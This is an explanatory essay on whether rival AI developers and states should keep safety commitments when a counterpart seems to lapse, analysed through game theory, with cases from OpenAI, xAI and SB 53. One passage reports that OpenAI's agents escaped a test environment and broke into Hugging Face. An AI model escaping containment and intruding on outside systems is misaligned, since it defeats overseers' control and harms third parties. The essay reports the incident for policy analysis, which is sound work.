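# Reciprocity in AI safety commitments when one side is seen as unreliable

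## Safety commitments between rivals and what counts as non-compliance

Companies and governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes promise precautions, such as testing a model before its release, delaying it or letting inspectors in. Such a promise is easier to keep when the rival keeps a similar one. Suppose two developers have each promised not to release any model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon until safeguards reliably block that help. The safeguards delay the first developer's release by three months. Halfway through the delay, the second developer releases a strong new model without mentioning biological tests. It may have run the tests and kept the results private, read its promise more narrowly than the first developer did, or skipped the work. The first developer cannot tell which, and half of its own delay still remains.

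A safety commitment is a promise to accept a burden, such as a delay, a safeguard or an inspection, to reduce the danger from AI. Developers usually make if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays it until certain protections are in place. In Karnofsky's example, the "if" is a tripwire, the point at which a model could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get advice on doing this, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it,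 which probably means pausing development once tests show that the tripwire is near.

This formula doesn't depend on what rivals do, but a developer that pauses while another keeps selling loses customers and perhaps its lead. Some companies have put a competitor clause into their policies, which makes their safeguards depend on rivals' actions. Other schemes include this dependence from the start. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop together when a model shows dangerous capabilities, has four versions: a voluntary pause that relies on public pressure, a collective agreement, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and a legal duty. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

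A counterpart is the company or state whose conduct another side watches when deciding whether to keep its own commitment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international means of slowing development by the end of July 2026. The signatories accepted that slowing down alone was not viable for any laboratory, and American policymakers similarly fear slowing down while China does not. American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in 2024. Companies and states differ in who can respond to a broken commitment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so a regulator can fine a company that does not. A government that believes another government has broken its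 word usually has to respond itself.

### Lapses, cheating, vague promises and rivals that promised nothing

A lapse is any failure to keep a commitment, deliberate or not. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Its reports on three later releases contained no such tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged a breach of SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the later models under an older framework of its own. Anyone who read the documents could see that the tiers were missing, whether or not this broke the law, and nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to deceive.

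A side can break a commitment without knowing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If OpenAI had promised a rival that it would keep its agents contained, it would have broken that promise days before it knew.

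Cheating is a lapse that is both deliberate and concealed, and an accuser needs evidence of both. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of that policy. Drew relied on company documents to show the violation. The charge of concealment had weaker support, from a critic who said that xAI was trying to do it "quietly".

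Sometimes the commitment itself is unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability, but it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", though Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

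Some promises are so loose that an outsider could hardly show a breach. Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework let the company decide case by case which protections suited which level of capability.

A developer can only violate a commitment it has made. If several developers agree to pause training together, a developer outside the agreement that continues training does not violate it, however much danger it adds. The others may have good reason to reconsider their pause, but they have learned nothing about whether the outsider keeps its promises. Safety ratings obscure the difference between breaking a commitment and never making one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, but a company can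 get such a grade either by breaking its promises or by having made very few.

### Acting on a belief

In the opening case, the first developer has to act before it knows which of these things has happened. It acts on perceived non-compliance, which is one side's belief that the other has lapsed, whether or not it has. A mistaken suspicion can therefore lead to the same response as a real breach, and an unnoticed lapse leads to none.

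In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's rivals had to judge whether it was keeping its safety commitments. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts suggested that OpenAI's models might already have reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified matching safeguards and security controls. A competitor following the news in July did not have OpenAI's test results or plans. If it had concluded that OpenAI was training past its own limit and sped up in response, the race would have accelerated just as much even if the experts were wrong. In September, OpenAI itself rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as critical for cybersecurity, as Forlini noted. That rating still did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its commitment, which depended on whether it had specified the safeguards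 in time.

The opposite problem is a lapse that rivals cannot see. In interviews for *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that developers had many times not deployed safeguards on models they ran internally, where outsiders cannot look. If a company had promised such safeguards, this would be a lapse, and its rivals would keep holding back because they believed it was too. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, expect the problem to be worse in a general pause, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that continues in secret while others stop could take the lead.

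### The payoffs of restraint

Whether a suspicion should change what a side does depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Game theorists study this with two players who each choose between two moves: to cooperate, which here means keeping a commitment, or to defect, which means dropping it. Four letters stand for the results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives their usual names. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting alone. R, the reward, goes to each side when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, falls to a side that cooperates alone. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one's own payoff written first, the possibilities are these:

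| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One's own side cooperates** | R, R = 3, 3 | S, T = 0, 5 |
| **One's own side defects** | T, S = 5, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the second developer keeps its safeguard, the first gets 5 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the second drops its safeguard, the first gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. The first developer does better by dropping its safeguard in either case, so that is its dominant move, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Both therefore drop their safeguards and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had kept them.

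The same four numbers in a different order make a different game:

| Game | Ordering | T, R, P, S | Best move if the other cooperates | Best move if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P > S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Defect | Defect |

(In the stag hunt R also exceeds P, and T also exceeds S; T and P may come in either order.)

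The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can leave and catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is the best result for both sides, and the worst result for either is to be the only one showing restraint. Two developers are in this position if each fears an accident more than it values being ahead. In another game, deadlock, both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual restraint, so an agreement between them has no value to either.

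How much a side's belief about its counterpart matters depends on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, the belief doesn't affect the best choice, because defecting is better whatever the counterpart does. In the stag hunt, a side should cooperate if it is sure its counterpart will and defect if it is sure of betrayal. The two sides may also have different payoffs. If one side has stag hunt payoffs and knows the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it will expect defection and defect too, even though it would have kept the agreement if the other side had.

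Analysts disagree about which game describes AI competition. Axios called the laboratories' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the same game for two states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches the most proficient people in every cognitive field). A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both show restraint, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. They then lower the value of joint racing to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophes such as a preventive war or a loss of control over the systems, and that of racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. Racing alone is now worth the same as joint restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

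That is slightly too strong. Racing still never leaves a side worse off than restraint would, and it leaves that side better off if the other races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls such a game a weak prisoner's dilemma. The game is a stag hunt only if a lone racer does strictly worse than it would under joint restraint, perhaps because it too could lose control of what it builds.

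Risk can also break a deadlock between rivals by making joint safety the better outcome for both. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs in each round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two players who always develop unsafely earn more per round than two who always develop safely. But unsafe play also builds up each player's private risk of losing the gains over the whole race. Two safe players can expect 59 points for every 68 that two unsafe players would collect if they kept their gains. Joint safety therefore has the higher expected score once the risk passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent, although the unsafe move still earns more in every individual round.

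Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while facing a possible disaster that would end both firms' profits. They mainly study equilibria in which each firm responds to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, in which the leader waits for safety work to catch up, is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can occur, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, much as in the stag hunt.

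It would be rash to assume that one game describes every commitment. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, match capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. They also had a language model sort 604 risks involving several actors into six standard games, and each risk fitted three on average, though they had asked for an inclusive sorting, which inflates the figure. Even so, a pledge to test models and a pledge to stop training them could easily have different payoffs for the same two companies.

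### Repeated play and the choice of reply

AI rivals release one model after another, and each can look at what the other did last time. Their rivalry can be treated as a repeated game, in which the same game is played over many rounds and a move can be rewarded or punished later. How much those later rewards and punishments matter depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 today if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. An endless run of such payoffs, counting today's, is worth 30 at δ = 0.9 but only 6 at δ = 0.5.

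The discount factor δ can represent impatience or doubt that there will be a next round. The mathematician John Nash observed in the early 1950s that the two are mathematically equivalent, since δ = 0.9 also describes a player who cares equally about all rounds but sees a 10% chance that the game will end after each one. A developer that expects someone to gain a decisive lead within a year therefore gives later rounds little weight. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more patient firms sustain pacing under a wider range of conditions.

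People disagree about what a side should do with its own commitments when it believes its counterpart is not complying, and about which replies preserve restraint or destroy it. They give four broad answers. One is to reply in kind by dropping the same sort of restraint, so that the rival gains nothing by lapsing. Another is to forgive a first apparent lapse and investigate it before doing anything hard to undo. A third is to keep the commitment regardless, because the safeguard protects people whatever the rival does. A fourth is to rely on verification, with inspections or technical checks arranged in advance so that neither side has to guess.

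## Tit-for-tat: how the threat of a reply in kind sustains restraint

Game theorists have analyzed replying in kind more fully than any other response. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by dropping a safeguard, whatever its rival does. If more rounds will follow, the rival can respond by dropping a safeguard too, and that threat can make restraint the better choice even for a developer that cares only about its own results.

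### How patient both sides must be

The harshest version of the threat is permanent retaliation, also known as grim trigger: a side keeps its commitment until the other lapses, and never keeps it again. Suppose a developer faces a rival that plays this way. If it keeps its own commitment, it collects R in every round, and the whole run is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If it lapses, it collects T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

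R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this comes to 2/4, so the next round must count at least half as much as the current one.

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It is more lenient than grim trigger, and its leniency leaves an opening. A developer can lapse, keep its commitment for one round while its rival retaliates, and lapse again once the rival has returned to restraint. It then collects T, S, T, S and so on. Each lapse brings an extra T − R at once and costs R − S a round later, so restraint is at least as good when T − R ≤ δ(R − S), or

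δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Here that is 2/3. The developer could also drop its commitment for good, which has the same value against tit-for-tat as against grim trigger, so tit-for-tat deters defection only if δ meets both conditions. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) proves that no other plan needs checking, because a tit-for-tat player remembers only one move. The table gives the value of three plans against a tit-for-tat player.

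| δ | Always cooperate | Alternate, starting with a lapse | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 14.0 |

At a discount factor of δ = 0.6, grim trigger would still keep a rival to its commitment, but tit-for-tat would not, because forgiving after one round weakens deterrence.

Both thresholds also rise with the temptation to lapse. In experiments published in 1965, Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah had people play seven versions of the game, and the rate of cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) recounts that the lowest rate came from the payoffs T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50. With those payoffs, both conditions require a δ of at least 49/51, or about 0.96. A developer that expects one undetected lapse to win it a decisive lead faces payoffs much closer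 to these than to the textbook ones.

The argument also requires that neither side know which round will be the last. If both know, nobody can punish a lapse in the final round, so both lapse there. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the final one, so they lapse in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even for patient players, lasting restraint is only one possible outcome. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of moves can produce, as long as each side averages more than it could secure alone, which here is 1 point. For example, one developer might keep its commitment in every round while the other keeps its own only in every second round. They would average 1.5 and 4 points, and the threat of permanent retaliation could sustain even this unequal arrangement.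 Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its play alone, however patient the players are. Two developers that expect each other to defect can therefore both keep defecting, which confirms their expectations.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A developer rarely knows which strategy its rival follows. Axelrod proved that if δ is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent, because the best response to a player who never cooperates is to always defect, while the best response to grim trigger is to keep cooperating. He held a tournament for computer programs to find out which strategies do well against a mixture of opponents.

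Game theorists from five disciplines sent in 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have earned 600 points each. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, was the simplest and won with an average of 504 points per game. The eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. Grim trigger came seventh among them because it never cooperated again with an opponent that had defected once.

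One entry, JOSS, shows how many points a little cheating could lose. It copied tit-for-tat, except that it defected after one in ten of its opponent's cooperative moves. Against tit-for-tat, its first such defection, on move 6, set off alternating retaliation. After its second, on move 25, both programs defected for the rest of the game. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but each could have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

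For the second tournament Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists, and all the entrants had read his analysis of the first. He announced that each move would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so nobody could plan a final defection. Tit-for-tat won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs never defected first, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. A gentler program, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row and would have won the first tournament. It came 24th in the second, partly because a program called TESTER exploited it without provoking retaliation by never defecting twice in a row.

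Axelrod also simulated a long series of further tournaments, or generations, in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that defected first, did well for about 200 generations by exploiting weak opponents. Those opponents then died out, and HARRINGTON had died out too by the thousandth generation. Tit-for-tat stayed in first place throughout.

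Axelrod attributed this success to four properties. Tit-for-tat is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It is retaliatory, so an opponent doesn't benefit from defecting. It is forgiving, which lets cooperation resume after one round of punishment. And it is clear enough for an opponent to work out that cooperating with it is the best plan.

Later work suggests that tit-for-tat's victory depended more on its setting than it first appeared. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, and a similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited tit-for-tat because programs cooperated on 75% of moves and many entrants had designed theirs to get along with it. When Knight and colleagues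 enlarged the field to 272 strategies, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top 16. Most of the leading strategies were produced by machine learning, and they cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

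Tit-for-tat's success also depended on how the tournament was scored. Rapoport and colleagues used the results of the first tournament to work out what would happen under every possible split of the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while the most successful program won 30%. It came last when programs were ranked by the number of opponents they beat, because tit-for-tat can never outscore the opponent it is playing.

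For a developer that mainly wants to avoid an accident, the number of rivals beaten doesn't matter, and Axelrod's total score is the better measure. But some governments and companies want to be ahead for its own sake. Axelrod noted that if players try to maximize their lead instead of their points, the game becomes zero-sum and constant defection is the dominant strategy at any δ. This is a more serious objection to applying tit-for-tat to an AI race than any result about rankings, because it holds however patient the players are.

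### Enforcing an unequal bargain

The folk theorem allows lopsided arrangements, and Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player impose them. That player needs to remember only the last round and cooperates with a fixed probability after each of its four possible results. For certain choices of the four probabilities, the two players' long-run average scores satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant because a determinant becomes zero in the proof.

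In one of their examples, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and never after mutual defection. Its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times its opponent's gain. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which earns it about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. Tit-for-tat is the fair case in the same family of strategies, where both gains are equal.

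A developer could use this extortion strategy by keeping a shared commitment just often enough that its rival's best reply was to keep it always. The rival would look perfectly reliable while getting a bad deal. Its only defense would be to refuse to cooperate, which would leave both worse off, in the hope that the extortioner would settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum, in which one side proposes an unfair split and the other can only accept or reject it.

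Extortion does badly when it spreads. Two players who both demand three times the other's gain can satisfy the demand only if neither gains anything, so they end up with 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies do not last in populations where successful behavior multiplies. When Knight and colleagues added strategies of this kind to the field from Axelrod's second tournament, a generous version came first and tit-for-tat came fourth. These results offer weak protection in AI, where a leading developer may face only two or three serious rivals and does not compete in such a population.

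### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

All of this assumes that a wronged side will retaliate. Game theorists check such assumptions by asking whether a pair of strategies is subgame perfect, meaning that neither side could gain by departing from its own strategy after any possible history of play, including histories the strategies would never produce. A pair of strategies fails this test if it relies on a threat that a player would rather not carry out when the time comes.

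Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have always cooperated, except that the second player lapsed in the last round. The first must now defect, while the second copies the first player's earlier move and cooperates. They then swap moves every round, forever. The first player collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). If it cooperates this round instead, mutual cooperation resumes immediately, and it collects 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), forgiving is better when 3(1 + δ) > 5, or δ > 2/3.

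The same threshold applies to deterrence, so any players patient enough to be safely deterred by tit-for-tat are also patient enough to prefer forgiving a lapse. At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 26.3 points and forgiving is worth 30. Two tit-for-tat players are still in equilibrium as long as neither lapses, but a rival that sees that forgiving is worth more may doubt that the punishment will come.

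Grim trigger passes the test. If the other side is going to defect forever, defecting forever is the best reply. But after a lapse, both sides would gain by agreeing to forget it, which game theorists call renegotiation. At δ = 0.9, defecting forever is worth 10 points to each side, while a fresh start is worth 30. A developer that foresees this can lapse, collect its 5 points and then propose the fresh start. This plan is worth 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 points, two more than keeping its word.

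Governments can be tempted to let a lapse pass, but both ignoring it and responding to it carry risks. Axelrod's example is the American response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Continuing business as usual might have encouraged the Soviet Union to try something similar later, but cutting back cooperation risked a cycle of retaliation that would be hard to stop.

One solution is a punishment that benefits the side imposing it. For example, after a lapse, the offender could be required to keep its commitment for one round while the other side drops its own, after which both return to restraint. The wronged side gets 5 in that round instead of 3, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The offender gets 0, but refusing would only delay the penalty, and accepting at once is better for it if δ is at least 1/3. The arrangement deters the original lapse if δ is at least 2/3, the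 same threshold as for tit-for-tat, but here the threat is credible. Under such an arrangement, an AI company that released a model too early might have to hold back its next one while its rival went ahead.

### Punishing without copying the lapse

When a developer responds to a rival's missing safeguard by removing its own, the public faces two unguarded models instead of one. Trade sanctions, exclusion from a shared research or testing scheme, or publicity that drives customers away could also deter a lapse, if the offender loses enough from them. A repentant offender loses R − S, or 3 points, when a tit-for-tat player retaliates for one round. A sanction that took 3 points from it one round later would deter the same lapse just as well, and the wronged side could keep its safeguard in place. A certain and immediate penalty of more than 2 points would make restraint the dominant move even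 in a single round.

Axelrod ruled out such penalties in his basic model because he wanted to know whether cooperation could arise without any authority. He assumed that players could neither make enforceable commitments nor change each other's payoffs. That assumption mostly holds for rival governments, but it no longer holds for developers subject to a law such as California's SB 53.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race with penalties of this kind. Two developers race through about 100 steps toward a large prize, working safely or unsafely at each step. Unsafe work costs less and is faster (1.5 times as fast in the main examples), but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If the chance of disaster is below 1/3, both developers do better working unsafely.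 If it is above 7/9, each does best individually by working safely. Between those values, both would be better off if both worked safely, but each has an incentive to cut corners.

Before the race, the developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement stands only if both join. A developer may then follow one of five strategies:

- join and keep the agreement, but never punish a cheat;
- join, keep the agreement and punish a partner that breaks it;
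- join and cheat;
- stay out and work unsafely in the open;
- stay out and work safely anyway.

The punishment slows the cheat, but it also slows the developer that imposes it. In a second version of the model, an outside institution slows the cheat without slowing the other developer. Han and colleagues then let a population of 100 developers imitate whichever strategies earned the most.

Where the danger was low, developers that stayed out of the agreement and worked unsafely took over. At the lower end of the dilemma range, those that joined and punished cheats prevailed, and at higher risk most developers worked safely without any agreement. Some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Punishment by an institution produced much the same pattern, though a weaker sanction had less effect in the dilemma range. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the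 developer had promised to work safely, also suppressed risk-taking where the danger was low, which is the over-regulation in the paper's title.

The result supports penalties for broken promises more firmly than it supports leaving everyone else alone. In the model, a disaster takes away the developer's winnings but does not harm the public, so the finding that unsafe work is sometimes best for everybody considers only the developers' welfare. The model also assumes that punishers recognize every violation and can slow a rival down, which would be hard if the rival were a foreign laboratory backed by its government. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one way to do this, and expect that any institution would have to be international.

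### What has to be true for the threat to work

The threat of a reply in kind works only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Axelrod gives the example of manufacturers close to bankruptcy, whose best customers start claiming that the goods are defective and refusing to pay. Rivals have a similar reason to stop keeping their commitments to a developer that seems about to fail or to win outright.

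Each side also has to see what the other did before it chooses again. If one side discovers a lapse late, the other profits from it for longer, so deterring the lapse requires a higher δ (the weight each side gives to future payoffs). A single mistaken report can send two strict tit-for-tat players into the same cycle of alternating retaliation as a real lapse.

Their moves have to be comparable as well. In the tournaments every move was either a cooperation or a defection, so copying was easy. If one company has promised to delay its releases and another to admit inspectors, neither can copy the other's lapse, and each has to judge what an equal reply would be. Rough equivalents can work when both sides understand them. In the trenches of the First World War, opposing units often spared each other as long as the restraint was mutual. A British officer who took over a quiet sector from the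 French learned that their practice was to fire two shots for every one that came over, but never to fire first. He reported that the Germans opposite understood this code well. Unlike AI laboratories in different countries, the opposing units had faced each other at close range for long periods.

Finally, the punishment has to hurt the offender more than it hurts the punisher. Under the standard payoffs, a reply in kind does this easily, since retaliating against an offender that has returned to restraint gives the punisher 5 points and the offender 0. But if the punisher made its commitment because it fears what an unguarded model could do, it might value releasing one alone at only 2 points. It would then lose a point by retaliating, because mutual restraint gives it 3. A rival that knows this has little reason to fear a reply in kind, so a threat to drop safeguards is least believable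 when it comes from the developers most worried about AI's dangers.

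## Errors and false alarms: why strict tit-for-tat breaks down

A threat to respond in kind also depends on accurate evidence. Developers sometimes drop a safeguard by accident or suspect a rival that has done nothing wrong. A developer playing strict tit-for-tat retaliates in both cases.

### How one mistake echoes

Suppose two developers both play tit-for-tat and have kept their commitments for three rounds. In round 4 the first one releases a model without a promised safeguard because an engineer changed the wrong setting. From then on, each copies what the other did a round earlier:

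| Round | First developer | Second developer | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keeps its commitment | Keeps its commitment | 3, 3 |
| 4 | Lapses by mistake | Keeps | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Keeps | Lapses in reply | 0, 5 |
| 6 | Lapses in reply | Keeps | 5, 0 |
| 7 | Keeps | Lapses in reply | 0, 5 |

Each developer now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and only another mistake can end the cycle. If the second developer forgets to retaliate in round 7, both return to restraint. But if the first developer instead lapses by accident in that round, both lapse, and each copies the other's lapse in every later round.

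Game theorists call random errors of this sort noise. Suppose that every move has a small chance ε of coming out as the opposite of what the player intended. Each move copies the other side's last move, which was itself a copy, and so on back to the start, with a chance of reversal at every step. The probability that a player cooperates in round t is therefore

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t,

which starts near 1 and sinks toward 1/2. The two players' moves in any one round come from separate chains of copies, so they are independent of each other. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points.

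A lower error rate only delays this decline. If 1% of moves go wrong, cooperation falls to 75% after about 34 rounds and to 57% after 100. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) credit Per Molander with showing that any amount of noise eventually reduces two tit-for-tat players to the payoffs of random play, an average of 2.25 per round.

### Accidental lapses and false alarms

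The engineer's mistake is an error of action. The first developer did something it had not intended, and it can find that out. An error of perception is a false alarm, a signal of non-compliance when the other side has complied. If the second developer had wrongly detected a lapse in round 4, it would still have retaliated in round 5, and the same alternation would have followed. But the two would disagree about who started it, because the first developer, having kept its commitment, would see the retaliation as an unprovoked breach, whereas after a real lapse it could recognize the retaliation as a response.

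A side that knows it made an error can explain it. Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* retells a British officer's story from the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing in the open on their parapets when a German salvo arrived. It did no damage, but both sides took cover and the British started swearing. A German then climbed back up, shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. The Germans could not have given that explanation if the British had only imagined the salvo.

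Better detection does not remove every dispute. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish misperception, in which a side observes an adversary's actions imperfectly, from misunderstanding, in which the sides may see the same act but interpret it differently. For example, most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan was consistent with the status quo, while China considered it a significant escalation. The argument over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex was similar, since both sides knew what the company had released but disagreed about what it had promised.

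### Four ways to stop the echo

Game theorists have proposed several changes to tit-for-tat. The table compares them using the standard payoffs. The middle columns assume that both players use the same strategy and make no further errors. The last column gives the most a rival could average over a long game by lapsing. Steady restraint would average 3 points.

| Strategy | After an accidental lapse | After a false alarm | Most a lapsing rival can average |
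|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Echo continues | Echo continues | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one lapse in three | Ends after two replies on average | Ends after two replies on average | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Ends after one reply | Echo continues | 2.5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Ends after one round of mutual defection | Ends after a one-sided defection and a mutual one | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | No reply | No reply | 4 |

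A generous tit-for-tat player lets a fixed share of the other side's lapses go unpunished. This works for both kinds of error because the player does not need to know who made the mistake. The highest forgiveness rate g that still deters a very patient rival is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first expression is the level of forgiveness above which a rival would gain from an occasional lapse. It comes from the same comparison as for tit-for-tat, except that retaliation now follows with probability 1 − g. The second is the level above which a rival would gain by lapsing all the time, since it would receive T whenever the generous player forgave and P otherwise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player can forgive at most one lapse in three.

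If 1% of moves go wrong, two players who forgive as often as the limit allows average about 2.97 points a round. That limit falls as the future counts for less, to about 26% at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where tit-for-tat only just deters a lapse. *A new preprint* (2025), which summarizes the enlarged rerun of Axelrod's second tournament, similarly recommends being quick to retaliate in short matches and generous in noisy settings. A developer that expects the AI race to end soon can therefore forgive less, even if its evidence is poor.

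Contrite tit-for-tat deals with a player's own accidents. The player starts out content and cooperates. If the other side lapses without cause, the player becomes provoked and defects until the other side cooperates. If the player itself lapses by accident, it becomes contrite and cooperates, accepting one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the opening example, the first developer would keep its commitment in round 6 and the cycle would end. After a false alarm, though, the accused player does not know it has a reason to be contrite, so it retaliates and the cycle continues.

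Wu and Axelrod say a contrite player does not risk exploitation, because it still punishes every unprovoked lapse by the other side. This holds only if the player knows for certain what it did. A developer that accepted retaliation whenever a rival accused it of a lapse would give the rival a reason to invent accusations.

A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move if it received one of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and otherwise switches. It therefore cooperates after any round in which both sides made the same move. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, and the low payoff makes both return to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund introduced the rule in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), after it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

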